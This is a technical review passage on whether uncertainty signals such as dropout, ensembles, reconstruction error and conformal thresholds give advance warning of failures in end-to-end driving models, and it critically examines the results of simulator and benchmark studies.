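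They compared dropout and deep ensembles with two monitors that do not use variance. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) introduced SelfOracle, which tries to reconstruct each camera image with a network trained on normal driving. A poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar scene. In its original test, SelfOracle predicted 77% of failures, up to six seconds ahead. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) introduced a monitor of the same name that treats unusual attention maps as a warning. These maps show which parts of the image influenced the steering most. In its original test, ThirdEye predicted 98% of failures, up to three seconds ahead.

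Each monitor needs a threshold, and Grewal and colleagues set it from normal driving alone, so the method needs no examples of failure. They recorded the signal on sunny laps, cut the recording into short windows and kept the highest score in each. They then fitted a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers with a shape κ and a scale θ, to those scores. The threshold t is the score that a chosen share γ of normal windows should stay below:

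$$P(\text{score} \le t \mid \kappa, \theta) = \gamma$$

With γ = 0.99, one normal window in 100 should raise a false alarm, and with γ = 0.999, one in 1,000. The study tested five levels, the strictest being 0.99999, which allows one false alarm in about 28 hours of driving with one-second windows. A few sunny laps take far less than 28 hours, so the threshold at that level depends on whether the far tail of the signal follows a Gamma curve.

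Grewal and colleagues scored each monitor one, two and three seconds before a failure. Their main measure is the F₃ score, which combines precision P and recall R and gives recall much more weight:

$$F_3 = \frac{10\,P\,R}{9\,P + R}$$

A monitor that catches every failure with a precision of 42% has an F₃ score of 88%, although more than half of its alarms are false. The score also depends on how common failures are in the test. If half of all test windows preceded a failure, a monitor that raised an alarm in every window would score 91%. Each cell of the table therefore lists precision / recall / F₃, in percent, averaged over the three groups of failures.

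| Monitor | 1 second before | 2 seconds before | 3 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 39 / 98 / 81 | 38 / 95 / 79 | 34 / 83 / 69 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 81 / 100 / 96 | 81 / 97 / 93 | 71 / 84 / 80 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 81 / 100 / 96 | 81 / 98 / 94 | 77 / 88 / 85 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 / 99 | 89 / 84 / 84 |
| SelfOracle | 67 / 94 / 89 | 60 / 79 / 75 | 53 / 64 / 61 |
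| ThirdEye | 25 / 93 / 69 | 25 / 89 / 66 | 24 / 82 / 62 |

Ensembles did clearly better than dropout, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Running 64 or 128 dropout passes instead of 32 did not help, as expected in theory, because the samples all share one set of weights. The difference between dropout and SelfOracle was not statistically significant. The ensemble of five was also the fastest monitor, taking 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, compared with 13.6 milliseconds for 32 dropout passes.

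Every monitor did worse at three seconds. Recall for the ensemble of five fell from 100% to 84% overall, and fell furthest in moderate weather, to 70%. An ensemble of 50 networks also caught 70% of failures there, which fits the prediction that the share of missed failures levels off above zero as an ensemble grows. In extreme weather, all three ensembles still caught every failure at three seconds, probably because heavy snow or darkness makes every image unfamiliar and keeps the signal high throughout the lap. An alarm in those conditions may be a response to the weather rather than the coming failure, so moderate weather and the mutants are a better test of whether variance gives advance warning.

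### How far to trust the 2024 figures

Grewal and colleagues state in their abstract that ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms", even with relatively few networks. This is true for the mutants, where the ensembles of 5 and 10 had a precision of 100%. But in extreme weather both had a precision of about 42%, so about 58 of every 100 alarms were false. Only the ensemble of 50 had no false alarms there, and its precision fell to 72% in moderate weather at three seconds. Grewal and colleagues also conclude that ensembles outperform SelfOracle under all conditions, but in extreme weather SelfOracle had an average F₃ of 92%, against 87% for the two smaller ensembles.

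It is also unclear what counts as a false alarm in these figures. According to the description of the method, false positives come from normal, sunny drives, but according to the discussion of the results, precision was measured in anomalous conditions. The difference matters because an alarm in a snowstorm may be quite sensible even if no failure follows, while a needless alarm on a clear day is a nuisance.

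Grewal and colleagues chose each method's threshold using the same 265 failures they scored it on. They report dropout and SelfOracle at γ = 0.99, the ensembles at 0.999 and ThirdEye at 0.95, because those levels gave the best scores. A real car would need its threshold fixed before its first failure. Choosing the threshold afterwards probably raises the ensembles' scores only a little, since they did well at all five levels tested. Dropout got worse above 0.99, so its scores depend more on the choice.

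A more basic issue is that the variance apparently did not come from the networks that had driven off the track. The recorded failures came from earlier work, and Grewal and colleagues had to train new copies of the driving network for dropout and the ensembles. In the mutant drives, this would mean that healthy networks disagreed about images recorded from a badly driven car. Such disagreement could make a useful monitor, but it would not show whether a faulty network's *own* variance warns of its errors, as a takeover switch based on one driving model requires.

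### From false alarm rates to alarms per hour

Failures are far rarer on the road than in these tests, which lowers precision. Suppose a car fails once in every 1,000 one-second windows, or about once every 17 minutes, which would be a terrible car. In a million windows there are 1,000 failures and 999,000 safe windows. A signal with the 73% and 28% rates that Michelmore and colleagues found would flag 730 failures and 279,720 safe windows:

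$$\text{precision} = \frac{730}{730 + 279{,}720} \approx 0.26\%$$

About one flag in 384 would be correct, and an hour of safe driving would contain roughly 1,000 flagged seconds.

Grewal and colleagues used a much stricter threshold for ensembles, γ = 0.999, which gives an expected false alarm rate of 0.1% per window in normal conditions. With one-second windows, that is still 3.6 false alarms an hour. If the same failure-prone car had a monitor with the 84% recall of the three-second result, about 46% of the alarms would be correct. If the car failed only once in 1,000 hours, the monitor would raise about 3,600 false alarms for each failure. The share of correct alarms shrinks as the car drives better, unless the false alarm rate falls along with the failure rate.

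### Tests on larger planners in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment on a large planner and logged its variance second by second before crashes. The closest study is *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, by Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025). They tested whether the spread of planned paths identifies plans that would lead to a collision, using mainly nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives. They counted a plan as a collision if it brought the car within one metre of another road user in the next three seconds.

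Xiong and colleagues ran UniAD's planner four times with dropout and measured how far apart the four paths ended. The AUC was 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.69. Michelmore and colleagues also found 0.64 for variance in 2018, but the tasks are so different that the match is probably a coincidence. Using ten passes raised UniAD's AUC only to 0.67. Ensembles of five did no better, with 0.60 for UniAD and 0.63 for VAD. Xiong and colleagues also ran UniAD in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that renders dangerous situations from recorded scenes. Dropout scored 0.50 there, the same as guessing, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.63.

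Part of the explanation may be that the spread between plans doesn't account for where other road users are. Five planners can safely disagree by several metres on an empty road, or agree closely on a path that hits a pedestrian. Xiong and colleagues had each ensemble member check its plan against its own predictions of other road users, and used the share of members that found an overlap as the score. This raised the AUC to 0.82 for UniAD and 0.70 for VAD. A single copy of each planner reached 0.79 and 0.72 with the same rule, so most of the improvement came from the rule rather than the ensemble.

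These are weakened versions of dropout and deep ensembles. The dropout affected only one layer near the end of UniAD. The ensemble members shared the parts of the network that process the camera images, and only the later parts were trained separately. If the shared part fails to detect a bus, every member plans as if the bus were not there, and their agreement gives no warning of the error. Disagreement among five planners trained from scratch might be a better warning, but they would need much more computation.

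Xiong and colleagues also trained a separate monitor on the planner's internal data and its predictions of other road users. Its AUC was about 0.90 on all four planners they tested, well above that of every variance score. Despite this, at one false alarm every two minutes it caught only 34% to 54% of the collision episodes, depending on the planner. It caught 71% to 84% at one false alarm every 30 seconds. Most of these episodes were not real crashes, since the label has a one-metre margin and the planner did not control the recorded car.

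Dropout did better in an easier test, which compared uncertainty with failure over whole drives. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) sorted 113,000 simulated drives into ten equal groups by dropout uncertainty. In the group with the lowest uncertainty, 1.01% of drives ended in a collision, a departure from the road or a failure to finish. In the highest group, 14.96% did, so most drives in that group still ended without a failure. This is good evidence that uncertainty is higher on more difficult drives, but it doesn't show how much warning uncertainty would give, because a drive can have high uncertainty at a moment unrelated to its failure.

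Uncertainty predicted failures only moderately well for Hydra-MDP, another large planner, on recorded scenes. *Centaur* (2025) predicted that the planner would fail on the current frame when uncertainty exceeded a threshold. The best uncertainty measure it compared, an entropy score, detected 62.8% of the failures.

The best figures for warning time on large planners come from learned monitors. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor on the internal data of three planners as they drove in the CARLA simulator. The failures were collisions, missed red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route. The monitor could flag at most 5% of safe frames, or three minutes per hour of safe driving. It raised an alarm in the two seconds before 50% of failures for the DriveTransformer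 planner, 73% for UniAD and 71% for VAD. The average warning was 0.7, 1.1 and 1.2 seconds respectively, with missed failures counted as zero. Without the missed failures, the averages are about 1.4 to 1.7 seconds, though the two-second window caps every warning at two seconds.

Some of those alarms would have occurred by chance. Liang and colleagues tested several baselines, including one that compares the planner's costs in the current scene with its costs in alternative versions of the scene. On DriveTransformer, this baseline's AUC was 0.496, no better than guessing, yet it raised an alarm before 32% of the failures. The learned monitor raised an alarm before 50% of failures on the same planner, which is a modest gain.

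Liang and colleagues did not test dropout or an ensemble, which measure how much predictions for the same frame vary. Their closest equivalent measures how much the car's plans and controls change from moment to moment. Its AUCs were 0.72 to 0.81, below the learned monitor's 0.83 to 0.87 but well above what Xiong and colleagues found for the spread of paths. The comparison between the two studies is rough because they defined failure differently.

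*EvoEye* (2026) reports longer warnings, with median times of 4.2 seconds in highway scenarios and 2.8 seconds in urban ones, at a target false positive rate of 5%. But EvoEye is also a learned monitor, and it was used on Baidu Apollo, which has separate modules whose signals it can compare. An end-to-end driving model may not expose the same signals, and no one has measured how early its variance would rise in traffic.

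## Tests under unfamiliar conditions

A warning matters most in conditions that were missing from the driving model's training. Grewal and colleagues varied the weather, but many of their alarms in heavy snow may have been responses to the snow rather than signs of a coming failure. Other researchers have changed the road layout, the city, the camera image or the controls, and tested whether uncertainty still correlates with error.

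### New road layouts

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained an ensemble of imitation models on drives from one town in the CARLA simulator and tested it on layouts that the town lacks. Each model k gives any proposed path y a density q_k(y | x), which is high if an expert driver would be likely to take that path in scene x. The uncertainty about a path is the variance of its log-density across the models:

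$$u(y) = \operatorname{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y\mid x)\big]$$

If three models assign log-densities of −2.0, −2.1 and −1.9 to the same path, the variance is about 0.007. It rises to about 12.7 if the log-densities are −2, −9 and −1.

When an obstacle has a free gap on each side, scattered steering angles raise a false alarm that this signal can avoid. If all the models give each route a similar, high density, the variance stays low.

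The planner also uses the ensemble to choose its path. The worst-case version scores each path by its lowest density across the models and picks the path with the highest score. A path with a high density under two models and a tiny one under the third therefore ranks below a path with a moderate density under all three. The other version scores each path by its average log-density across the models.

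Filos and colleagues built a benchmark called CARNOVEL, with 27 scenes that include roundabouts, hills and turns that are not right angles. They ran each method ten times in each scene. The table lists the percentage of trials in which the car reached the destination without an infraction.

| Scenes | Single model | Ensemble, average | Ensemble, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74.3 | 84.3 | 87.1 |
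| Hills | 70.0 | 97.5 | 87.5 |
| Roundabouts | 20.0 | 38.0 | 42.0 |
| Busy town | 47.1 | 64.5 | 62.7 |

The results are noisy. The largest gains on hills and roundabouts are only about twice their standard errors, and the gains on the other scenes are less certain. Even the better ensemble failed in 58% of the roundabout trials, so a car that drove this way would often need help.

Filos and colleagues tested disagreement as a warning by collecting 50 crashes for each method and looking at the uncertainty four seconds before each one. They describe the ensemble's variance as a useful detector, whereas the density from a single model could not detect the crashes. The second result agrees with Kendall and Gal's finding that data uncertainty alone does not identify unfamiliar inputs. The detector's performance is hard to judge because they present the result as a plot, report no AUC or false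 alarm rate in the text, and do not describe the safe moments used for comparison.

A variant called AdaRIP asks an expert for help when the variance of the chosen path passes a threshold. The car follows the expert's path, stores it as a new training example and updates its models during the drive. On the hardest scenes, the success rate rose with the number of demonstrations, although Filos and colleagues warn that such updates can erase earlier learning. The expert could be a human driver, but in the tests it was CARLA's autopilot, which, unlike a human, does not need time to look up and understand the road. Filos and colleagues also chose the threshold using the results from the CARNOVEL crashes, so the test does not show whether a threshold set on familiar roads would work on unfamiliar ones.

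### New cities and error-retention curves

*Shifts* (Malinin, Band and colleagues, 2021) tested versions of the same method on recorded traffic. The dataset has 600,000 ten-second scenes from the self-driving cars of the Russian company Yandex. The models use the first five seconds to predict where other vehicles will go in the next five. This task is motion prediction rather than end-to-end driving. The models receive a detailed map and the positions of nearby road users instead of camera images, and they do not control a car.

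The models trained on scenes from dry days in Moscow. The shifted test scenes came from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor and included rain or snow. For a single simple imitation model, the closest of its predicted paths was 31% farther from the true path in the shifted scenes than in new scenes from Moscow.

Malinin and colleagues measured how useful the uncertainty estimates were with error-retention curves, which simulate a handover to a human who makes no errors. They sorted the predictions by uncertainty, replaced the most uncertain ones with the correct answers, and recorded how the average error fell as they replaced more. A smaller area under the curve is better.

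Suppose eight of ten predictions have an error of 1 and the other two have an error of 10, for an average of 2.8. Handing over the two bad ones lowers the average to 0.8. Handing over two at random lowers it to 2.24 on average, and handing over two good ones lowers it only to 2.6.

The area depends on the model's overall error as well as its ranking, so it should be compared with a random baseline. The single model's average path error, weighted by its confidence in each path, was 1.164. With a random order, the error would fall in a straight line to zero, giving an area of 0.582. The actual area was 0.293, about half of that, so the uncertainty identified many of the worst predictions. An ensemble of five had an average error of 1.082 and an area of 0.258, 48% of its random baseline. Most of the reduction in area came from lower error, not better ranking. The ranking seems to have improved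 more on a likelihood-based measure designed for scenes with several possible routes, where the area fell by 18%, from 12.91 to 10.57, although the average error fell by only 4%.

The same uncertainty scores could not distinguish Moscow from the new cities, with an AUC of 0.53 for the single model and 0.52 for the ensemble. A takeover switch may not need this ability, since many scenes in a new city are easy. A signal that reliably detects fog or a foreign city may still be a poor guide to which predictions are wrong. In the weather-forecasting part of the benchmark, for example, the variance between ensemble members was better than the total variance at detecting unfamiliar climates and seasons (AUC 0.78 versus 0.66), but slightly worse at finding errors.

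### Ranking and calibration

Retention curves mainly test ranking, meaning whether wrong cases have higher uncertainty than right ones. Calibration is a separate property that measures how well predicted uncertainty matches actual error. If a model gives each of 100 frames a 90% chance of being safe, about 90 of them should be safe. For a steering model, the predicted variance should match the average squared error. Researchers often measure calibration by grouping predictions with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its actual success rate. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of the differences.

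If 95% of frames are safe, a monitor that gives every frame a 95% chance of being safe is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help decide when to hand over control because it scores every frame the same. Variances that are all ten times too small can still rank the frames perfectly.

A takeover switch needs predictive variance to rank dangerous frames above safe ones, because otherwise no threshold can separate them. It also needs a threshold that still works when conditions change. If darkness halved every variance, the AUC for night driving would stay the same, but a threshold set in daylight would miss many failures.

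Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, measured both properties on a DonkeyCar, a small model car that drives itself around an indoor track using camera images. A separate network used a single image to estimate the probability that the car would be close enough to its intended path up to 50 steps later. The team trained this network and the image model used for the correction only on normal drives, then introduced four faults that were absent from the training data.

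| Fault | AUC of the safety estimate | ECE before correction | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 0.676 | 0.365 | 0.165 |
| Blur | 0.774 | 0.221 | 0.098 |
| Disturbed steering and throttle | 0.763 | 0.251 | 0.076 |
| Delayed or frozen images | 0.756 | 0.259 | 0.127 |

The AUC was 0.944 in normal driving. Every fault lowered it, and darkness lowered it the most. After correction, the average ECE was 0.116, compared with 0.184 for the best existing method tested.

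Their correction relies mainly on a network that reconstructs the camera image. When the reconstruction is poor, the method raises a "temperature" T and uses it to reduce the confidence of the estimate p:

$$\tilde p = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{T}\right)$$

The method averages the estimates for the original image and eight slightly altered copies. It then rescales the average. With T = 3, a 95% chance of being safe becomes 73%.

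The benefit for a takeover switch depends on its threshold. Dividing by T moves a probability towards 0.5 but never across it, so a switch that hands over below 0.5 would act on the same frames with or without this step, while one set at 0.8 would hand over more often. The order of the estimates does not change among images with the same temperature, so better calibration cannot correct a bad ranking of those images.

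Mao and colleagues also compared methods for detecting that something had changed. Monte Carlo dropout had an average AUC of 0.485, which is no better than guessing, while reconstruction error reached 0.830. Reconstruction error even detected the control faults, because the disturbed car moved to positions from which the track looked unfamiliar. These results are evidence against using dropout to detect shifts, but as the weather forecasts showed, they don't show how well dropout ranks errors.

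### Vision-language driving models

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five vision-language models on questions about driving scenes, first with clean images and then with artificial glare, fog, motion blur or blurred patches on the lens. One of the models, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, can also plan paths. The table compares clean images with glare for 1,117 questions about recorded city scenes, such as how many objects of a certain kind are visible. The AUC measures whether wrong answers had higher uncertainty than right ones.

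| Model | Accuracy (%), clean → glare | AUC, clean → glare | ECE, clean → glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 → 29.5 | 0.670 → 0.600 | 0.495 → 0.634 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 → 29.8 | 0.635 → 0.551 | 0.547 → 0.633 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 → 37.2 | 0.647 → 0.521 | 0.295 → 0.404 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 → 36.4 | 0.616 → 0.549 | 0.238 → 0.220 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 → 45.1 | 0.517 → 0.552 | 0.191 → 0.219 |

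Glare worsened the ranking for four of the five models. Alpamayo had the highest accuracy and the lowest calibration error, but on clean images its uncertainty was almost useless for identifying wrong answers. DriveFusionQA showed an even clearer split between calibration and error detection on 1,000 questions based on French driving theory tests. With clean images, it had the lowest calibration error (ECE) of the five models, 0.135, but an AUC of 0.49, so choosing a model by calibration alone would have selected one whose uncertainty gave no help in deciding when to hand over control.

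These results come from answering questions, not driving, and a model can miscount the parked cars in a picture and still plan a safe route past them. The results still show that a driving model's stated confidence needs a separate ranking test, and that a good result on clean images may not hold when the sun is low.

### SUPER-AD and errors in the map

Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SUPER-AD* that uncertainty estimates can become unreliable where a planner most needs them. They criticise methods in which a network predicts road boundaries as lines and attaches a confidence to each. That confidence is useful only if the predicted boundary is roughly right. If rain hides a kerb and the network draws it two metres too far out, the confidence applies to a line in the wrong place.

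Their alternative estimates uncertainty for every pixel of an overhead map. The network samples many possible labels for a pixel and averages them into a probability p that the car can drive there. With H as the entropy of that probability, scaled from 0 to 1, the pixel's safety score is:

$$S = p\,(1-H) + 0.5\,H$$

A pixel with p = 0.9 has a score of 0.71 because its entropy, about 0.47, moves the score towards 0.5. A path receives the score of its least safe pixel, and the planner discards any path that crosses pixels labelled as non-drivable.

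On difficult and safety-critical scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark, Ryu and colleagues' basic planner scored 59.70. Adding uncertainty about boundary lines lowered the score slightly, to 59.02. A version with a pixel map and its uncertainty scored 69.19, but the pixel map without uncertainty scored 66.55, so uncertainty accounts for only 2.64 points of the 9.49-point improvement over the basic planner.

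These scores fit the argument but do not test it directly, because Ryu and colleagues measured driving quality, not whether wrong boundaries had misleading confidence. They cite a survey for the claim itself. Their method has a similar weakness, since a network that confidently labels a ditch as road gives it a high p and almost no entropy. The method models only data uncertainty, and they leave model uncertainty to future work. Mao and colleagues provide better evidence for the general concern, because the ranking of their safety estimates was worst in the dark, where a driver would most want a warning.

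### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a threshold with a guaranteed miss rate. Suppose engineers have 99 recorded paths that led to collisions, each with a danger score from a monitor. They sort the scores from highest to lowest and use the 90th as the threshold. If the next dangerous path comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the order. It will therefore reach the threshold with a probability of at least 90%. For n recorded paths and an accepted miss rate α, the threshold is the score at position

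$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The guarantee holds even if the monitor is poor, but a poor monitor needs such a low threshold that it raises alarms almost constantly. The method also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the old and new cases were equally likely to arrive in any order, and a distribution shift breaks that assumption.

In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied conformal prediction to paths from SimLingo, a vision-language driving model, in CARLA. A separate vision-language model, Qwen or Cosmos, scored the danger of each path from the camera image with the path drawn on it, so the test did not involve SimLingo's own variance. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds led to a collision. Marques and colleagues aimed to flag 90% of the unsafe paths and tested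 on 15,321 frames from scenarios left out of the calibration.

| Rule | Unsafe frames flagged (%), Qwen / Cosmos | Safe frames flagged (%), Qwen / Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 4.6 / 39.1 | 0.3 / 1.9 |
| Same conformal thresholds in all scenes | 77.5 / 80.5 | 27.7 / 30.4 |
| Conformal thresholds adjusted to the scene | 89.6 / 88.4 | 51.8 / 44.5 |

The fixed thresholds were meant to miss at most 10% of the unsafe frames, but in the new scenarios they missed about 20%. The adjusted version, which gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the current scene, came close to the target but flagged about half of the safe frames. Only about one in four of its alarms was correct, even though 16% of the test frames were unsafe, far more than on an ordinary road. Conformal prediction can control the share of unsafe frames missed, but the number of false alarms still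 depends on how well the score ranks the frames.

Marques and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability may not hold in their experiments. Frames from the same drive are also alike, so thousands of them contain much less information than thousands of separate drives. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) therefore uses the whole drive session, not the single planning window, as the unit of calibration.

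*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) isolates the effect of a shift in conditions with a simpler experiment. The predictor assumes that a vehicle will keep its speed and heading, and conformal prediction sets the radius of a circle that should contain the vehicle's true endpoint 90% of the time. When the calibration used only vehicles driving straight, the circle contained 67% of the endpoints of turning vehicles. A circle that meets the 90% target can also be too wide to be useful. In a separate calibration, the radius grew from about 1 metre for predictions half a second ahead to about 27 metres for predictions six seconds ahead, wider than most roads.

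### Which conditions matter

Variance can be expected to rise when conditions degrade the image, but not when an ordinary-looking scene develops in an unusual way, because the model then has nothing unusual to detect. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports that uncertainty about road edges and lane markings rose in rain, at night and behind trees. It also describes a failure on a simple road, where the model predicted a straight path but the true path moved unexpectedly to the left.

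There is less evidence on ensemble diversity, because none of these experiments varied it directly. Filos and colleagues trained each member on a different resample of the recorded drives, which should make the members less alike, but they did not compare this with training on identical data. In the Shifts benchmark, an ensemble of five of the more complex imitation models had a larger retention area than a single such model on the likelihood measure (15.16 against 14.32), but a smaller area on path error (0.411 against 0.458). Adding members therefore does not reliably improve the signal.

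Ambiguous scenes make a model's predictions vary for reasons that have little to do with error. *LUNA-AD* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a junction without traffic lights, where both yielding and proceeding may be valid. Malinin and colleagues suggest that their scores may have failed to distinguish the familiar cities from the new ones because both contain this kind of data uncertainty.

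Recalibration can restore a threshold after conditions shift, but it needs examples from the new conditions, including failures. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms as reasons why a guarantee based on the training conditions may no longer hold. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) points out that other road users adjust their behaviour when a planner starts to act on its uncertainty, so using the threshold can itself cause a shift. Engineers who calibrate a threshold on drives where the car does not act on its uncertainty would therefore have to check it again on drives where the car slows down or hands over control.

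## Simulator tests of the switch

Several research groups have made the car slow down, stop or pass control to another program when uncertainty is high. These tests bear on the claim that acting on the uncertainty signal prevents crashes without causing new ones. None of the driving tests included a human driver, so they provide no evidence on takeovers by a human.

### Three warnings in CARLA

In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) placed a car 40 metres from a stationary vehicle on a simulated road. Their driving model, a modified PilotNet, chose among steering classes. They fixed its early layers and treated only the weights of the last few layers as uncertain, so they could compare many versions of the network without rerunning all of it.

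Their main signal is decision confidence, the share of sampled networks whose output lies close to the action the car has chosen. With π(o) as the chosen steering for image o, f_w(o) as the output of a network with sampled weights w, and ε as the tolerance, it is:

$$\eta = P_w\big(\,|f_w(o) - \pi(o)| \le \varepsilon\,\big)$$

In the invented example of an obstacle with a gap on each side, five networks gave −8, 9, −7, 8 and 8 degrees. With ε set to 1 degree, the confidence is 0.6 if the car steers at 8 degrees, because three of the five outputs are close enough. If the car steers at the mean of 2 degrees, straight into the obstacle, the confidence is zero. The variance is 60.4 in both cases, so decision confidence has an advantage here. It doesn't help in a silent failure, because the confidence is 1 if all five networks steer at about 2 degrees into a bend that needs 15.

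Michelmore and colleagues combined this signal with mutual information to give three levels of warning:

| Decision confidence | Mutual information | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | 0.45 or less | None |
| 0.7 or more | Above 0.45 | Slow down |
| From 0.6 up to 0.7 | Any | Slow down and alert the operator |
| Below 0.6 | Any | Brake and tell the operator to take control |

The switch raised the probability of a safe run in an unfamiliar scene from 0.00 to 0.90 (±0.05). In the scene the network had trained on, the probability was 1.00, and the car never stopped for a human takeover. These figures are for a network trained with variational inference, which learns an average and a spread for each uncertain weight, not for dropout or a deep ensemble.

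The improvement is large, but the test conditions favoured the switch. Michelmore and colleagues first ran the car without it, watched how the uncertainty changed as the car approached the obstacle, and chose thresholds that would catch a similar rise, so the thresholds came from the same kind of scene as the test. Stopping is also the right response to a stationary vehicle, so a rule that stopped the car everywhere would have scored 1.00. The test in the familiar scene rules out such a crude rule, but it covers only one scene, and the paper is not clear about what made the other scene unfamiliar.

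### How many runs a safety figure needs

The margin of 0.05 comes from a formula for the number of simulated runs. If θ is the accepted margin and γ is the accepted probability that the estimate misses by more than θ, the number of runs n must satisfy:

$$n > \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}$$

With the margin and γ both set to 0.05, the formula gives 200 × ln 40, or about 737.8, so 738 runs are enough. Halving the margin to 0.025 raises the number to 2,952, while cutting γ to 0.01 raises it only to 1,060. The formula holds however the car works, but the result applies only to the simulated scene, with the mix of starting positions and weather the researchers chose.

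Even if the car drove 738 familiar runs without a stop, the true rate could still be about one needless stop in 250 runs, or one every 10 kilometres at roughly 40 metres per run.

The same formula applies to decision confidence, with sampled networks in place of runs. Separating a confidence of 0.6 from one of 0.7 requires a margin of about 0.05, which takes 738 sampled networks for every camera frame. The 128 passes that the same group used in 2018 would give a margin of 0.12, which is wider than the gap between the two thresholds. The actual error is usually smaller than the formula gives. With a deep ensemble of five, the confidence can only be a multiple of 0.2, so a threshold of 0.7 requires at least four of the networks to agree with the chosen action.

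### The roundabout

Michelmore and colleagues also compared three ways of estimating the uncertain weights in a test without the switch, in which the car entered a roundabout and took the first exit. A run was safe if the car stayed within set boundaries. Variational inference had a safety probability of 0.91 across the weather conditions, and its failures were mostly drifts into the centre lane. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which makes fewer assumptions about the distribution of the weights, had a safety probability of 0.766 because its wide variance caused more runs to leave the boundaries. A method with wide variance may therefore be useful for warnings but drive worse.

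Monte Carlo dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training weather, but its score fell from 0.87 to 0.58 once rain was included. Testing only in clear weather would have favoured the method that later failed badly in the wet. Michelmore and colleagues expect that retraining in all weathers would fix this, and they propose using such scores to decide where to collect more data. The test measured only steering, so it does not show whether dropout's confidence also fell in the rain, which a takeover switch would need it to do.

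### Braking when planned speeds disagree

Wintel and colleagues tested EnDfuser's braking rule in simulated towns with other traffic. The rule sets the target speed to zero when the variance of the speeds implied by the 128 candidate paths exceeds a threshold, λ. A λ of 0.4 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.63 metres per second, or 2.3 km/h. The car follows one randomly selected path, so a wide spread of speeds means that it may have picked a bad one.

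The simulator tests used two CARLA benchmarks. LAV tests the car in towns that were not in its training data, while Longest6 uses the training towns but has denser traffic. The driving score multiplies the share of each route completed by a factor that falls with every collision or red-light violation.

| Benchmark and rule | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Vehicle collisions per km | Timeouts |
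|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAV, no rule | 76.4 | 98.7 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| LAV, λ = 0.4 | 78.1 | 98.9 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| LAV, λ = 0.3 | 77.1 | 98.7 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Longest6, no rule | 62.6 | 91.8 | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Longest6, λ = 0.4 | 61.9 | 90.1 | 1.02 | 0.20 |
| Longest6, λ = 0.3 | 61.6 | 91.6 | 1.11 | 0.17 |

The paper's main result is the 1.7-point rise on LAV, which it reports as 1.7%. On Longest6, the rule with λ = 0.4 also reduced collisions, but the car ran out of time more often and the driving score fell slightly.

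Chance could explain the gain on LAV. Each score is an average of 27 evaluations with a standard deviation of 4 or 5 points. If those evaluations were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, but they used only three trained networks, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Wintel and colleagues acknowledge the noise. The lower threshold should also have produced more braking and fewer collisions, but it did not change the collision rate on Longest6. Increasing the number of steps that refine each path from two to four, without any rule, raised the LAV score to the same 78.1.

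*Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) notes that CARLA gives different outcomes even when researchers repeat the same traffic settings, and that the driving score cannot distinguish stopping from continuing. In scenes where the right decision was sometimes to stop, the planner BridgeDrive had the fourth-highest driving score, 71.8, but the lowest decision accuracy of any driving model, 0.26. A braking rule could therefore improve the car's decisions without improving this score, or the reverse.

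Any braking rule might reduce crashes simply by slowing the car. Wintel and colleagues checked this on LAV by lowering EnDfuser's speed by 0.5 or 1 km/h everywhere. The larger reduction raised the driving score about as much as the braking rule did, but with more timeouts. They conclude that the rule tends to brake in potentially dangerous situations. The comparison is appropriate, but the differences are again small.

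### What high variance marked

In the same study, Wintel and colleagues watched recordings of the 100 highest peaks in EnDfuser's speed variance from one full Longest6 evaluation. In 83 cases the car was interacting with other road users, and in 36 of those it was changing lanes or crossing a junction. They could see no cause for the other 17 peaks. Seven of the 100 scenes contained a collision, and nine more contained unsafe behaviour such as cutting off other traffic or stopping for no reason.

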